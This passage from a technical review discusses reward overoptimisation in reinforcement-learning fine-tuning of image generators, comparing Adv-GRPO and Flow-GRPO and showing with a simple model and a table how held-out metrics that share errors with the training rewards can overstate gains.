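Twelve evaluators compared images for 100 prompts in each setting. They preferred Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO for image quality 70.0% of the time when PickScore was the reward, and for aesthetics 85.3% of the time when OCR was the reward. They also judged Flow-GRPO's images to be worse than the original generator's in quality with PickScore, and in both quality and aesthetics with OCR. These ratings are direct human evidence of overoptimisation.

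Adv-GRPO reduced the damage, but Mao and colleagues report that quality still fell somewhat compared with the original generator when training on PickScore, as did aesthetic appeal when training on OCR. They got better results by replacing PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The classifier learns to separate reference images from generated ones, using both the whole image and small patches. People preferred this version to the original generator for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and it also improved quality and prompt match.

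Some of the gain comes from the reference images, which contain information about good pictures that the original rewards lacked. But imitation doesn't explain all of it, because people preferred the DINOv2 version to supervised fine-tuning more than 70% of the time for both aesthetics and quality.

The study has other limitations. Its main Flow-GRPO baseline seems to have had no KL penalty, since a version with one is listed separately, with a lower PickScore of 21.84 and text accuracy of 0.80. The human study is also described inconsistently. The total of 12,000 judgements in the main text would require all twelve evaluators to answer every question, but according to the appendix, three people answered each one.

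The researchers also trained Flow-GRPO on PickScore and OCR together. Text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the original generator's score. They say combining rewards can reduce hacking, but the weights are hard to balance. None of their ten human comparisons included this version, so we don't know whether people would prefer the images produced by retraining one reward or by adding another.

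### Why held-out metrics can flatter an ensemble

When researchers have no human ratings, they usually check for hacking with a metric that they didn't use in training. But that metric can have the same flaws as the rewards, in which case it also gives higher scores to images that exploit those flaws.

The normal model from the previous section shows the size of this effect. Let the held-out metric be the gold value plus an error, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between that error and the error of each training reward. If all errors have variance $\sigma^2$, best-of-n selection raises the held-out metric by

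$$(1 + \rho\sigma^2) \times \text{gold gain}.$$

If $\rho$ is zero, the gain measured by the metric equals the true gain on average. If $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the measured gain is 1.8 times the true gain. The table compares three choices of reward for best-of-64 selection.

| Rewards used for selection | Gold gain | Gain on the held-out metric |
|---|---|---|
| One, sharing errors with the metric | 1.66 | 2.98 |
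| Four, sharing errors with each other and the metric | 1.72 | 3.10 |
| Two, with errors unrelated to each other or the metric | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The two unrelated rewards select the best images, but the metric ranks them last and ranks the four similar rewards first. A researcher who used this metric to choose an ensemble would therefore choose the one whose rewards share errors.

Image rewards can easily share weaknesses because many of them build on CLIP. Kim and Sim acknowledge that checking a generator trained on HPSv2 with PickScore and ImageReward is meaningful only if the reward models have complementary weaknesses. ImageReward is the safer check because PickScore, like HPSv2, builds on CLIP.

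Some metrics tend to score images higher when they contain a fault. The aesthetic predictor gave the distorted image a higher score in 58% of Hong and colleagues' pairs. If a change in training produced more of these distortions, the predictor's average score could rise even as people liked the images less. Adding other metrics that also score distorted images higher would make the result look more certain without making it more reliable.

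Newer judges can also disagree about whether a combination of rewards improves a generator. When Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram-4 on their preference model and checklist, with an OCR reward to protect lettering, the result won 40.1% of comparisons with the original according to Gemini but 57.9% according to GPT-5.4. The choice of judge would therefore have determined whether a developer released the trained generator.

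If a held-out metric measures the same quality as the training reward, a fall in the metric is more informative than a rise. A rise could come from better images, from errors that the metric shares with the reward, or from both. These shared errors push both scores up, so a fall means that the images got worse by enough to outweigh them. If the metric measures a different quality, a fall may only mean that training neglected that quality.
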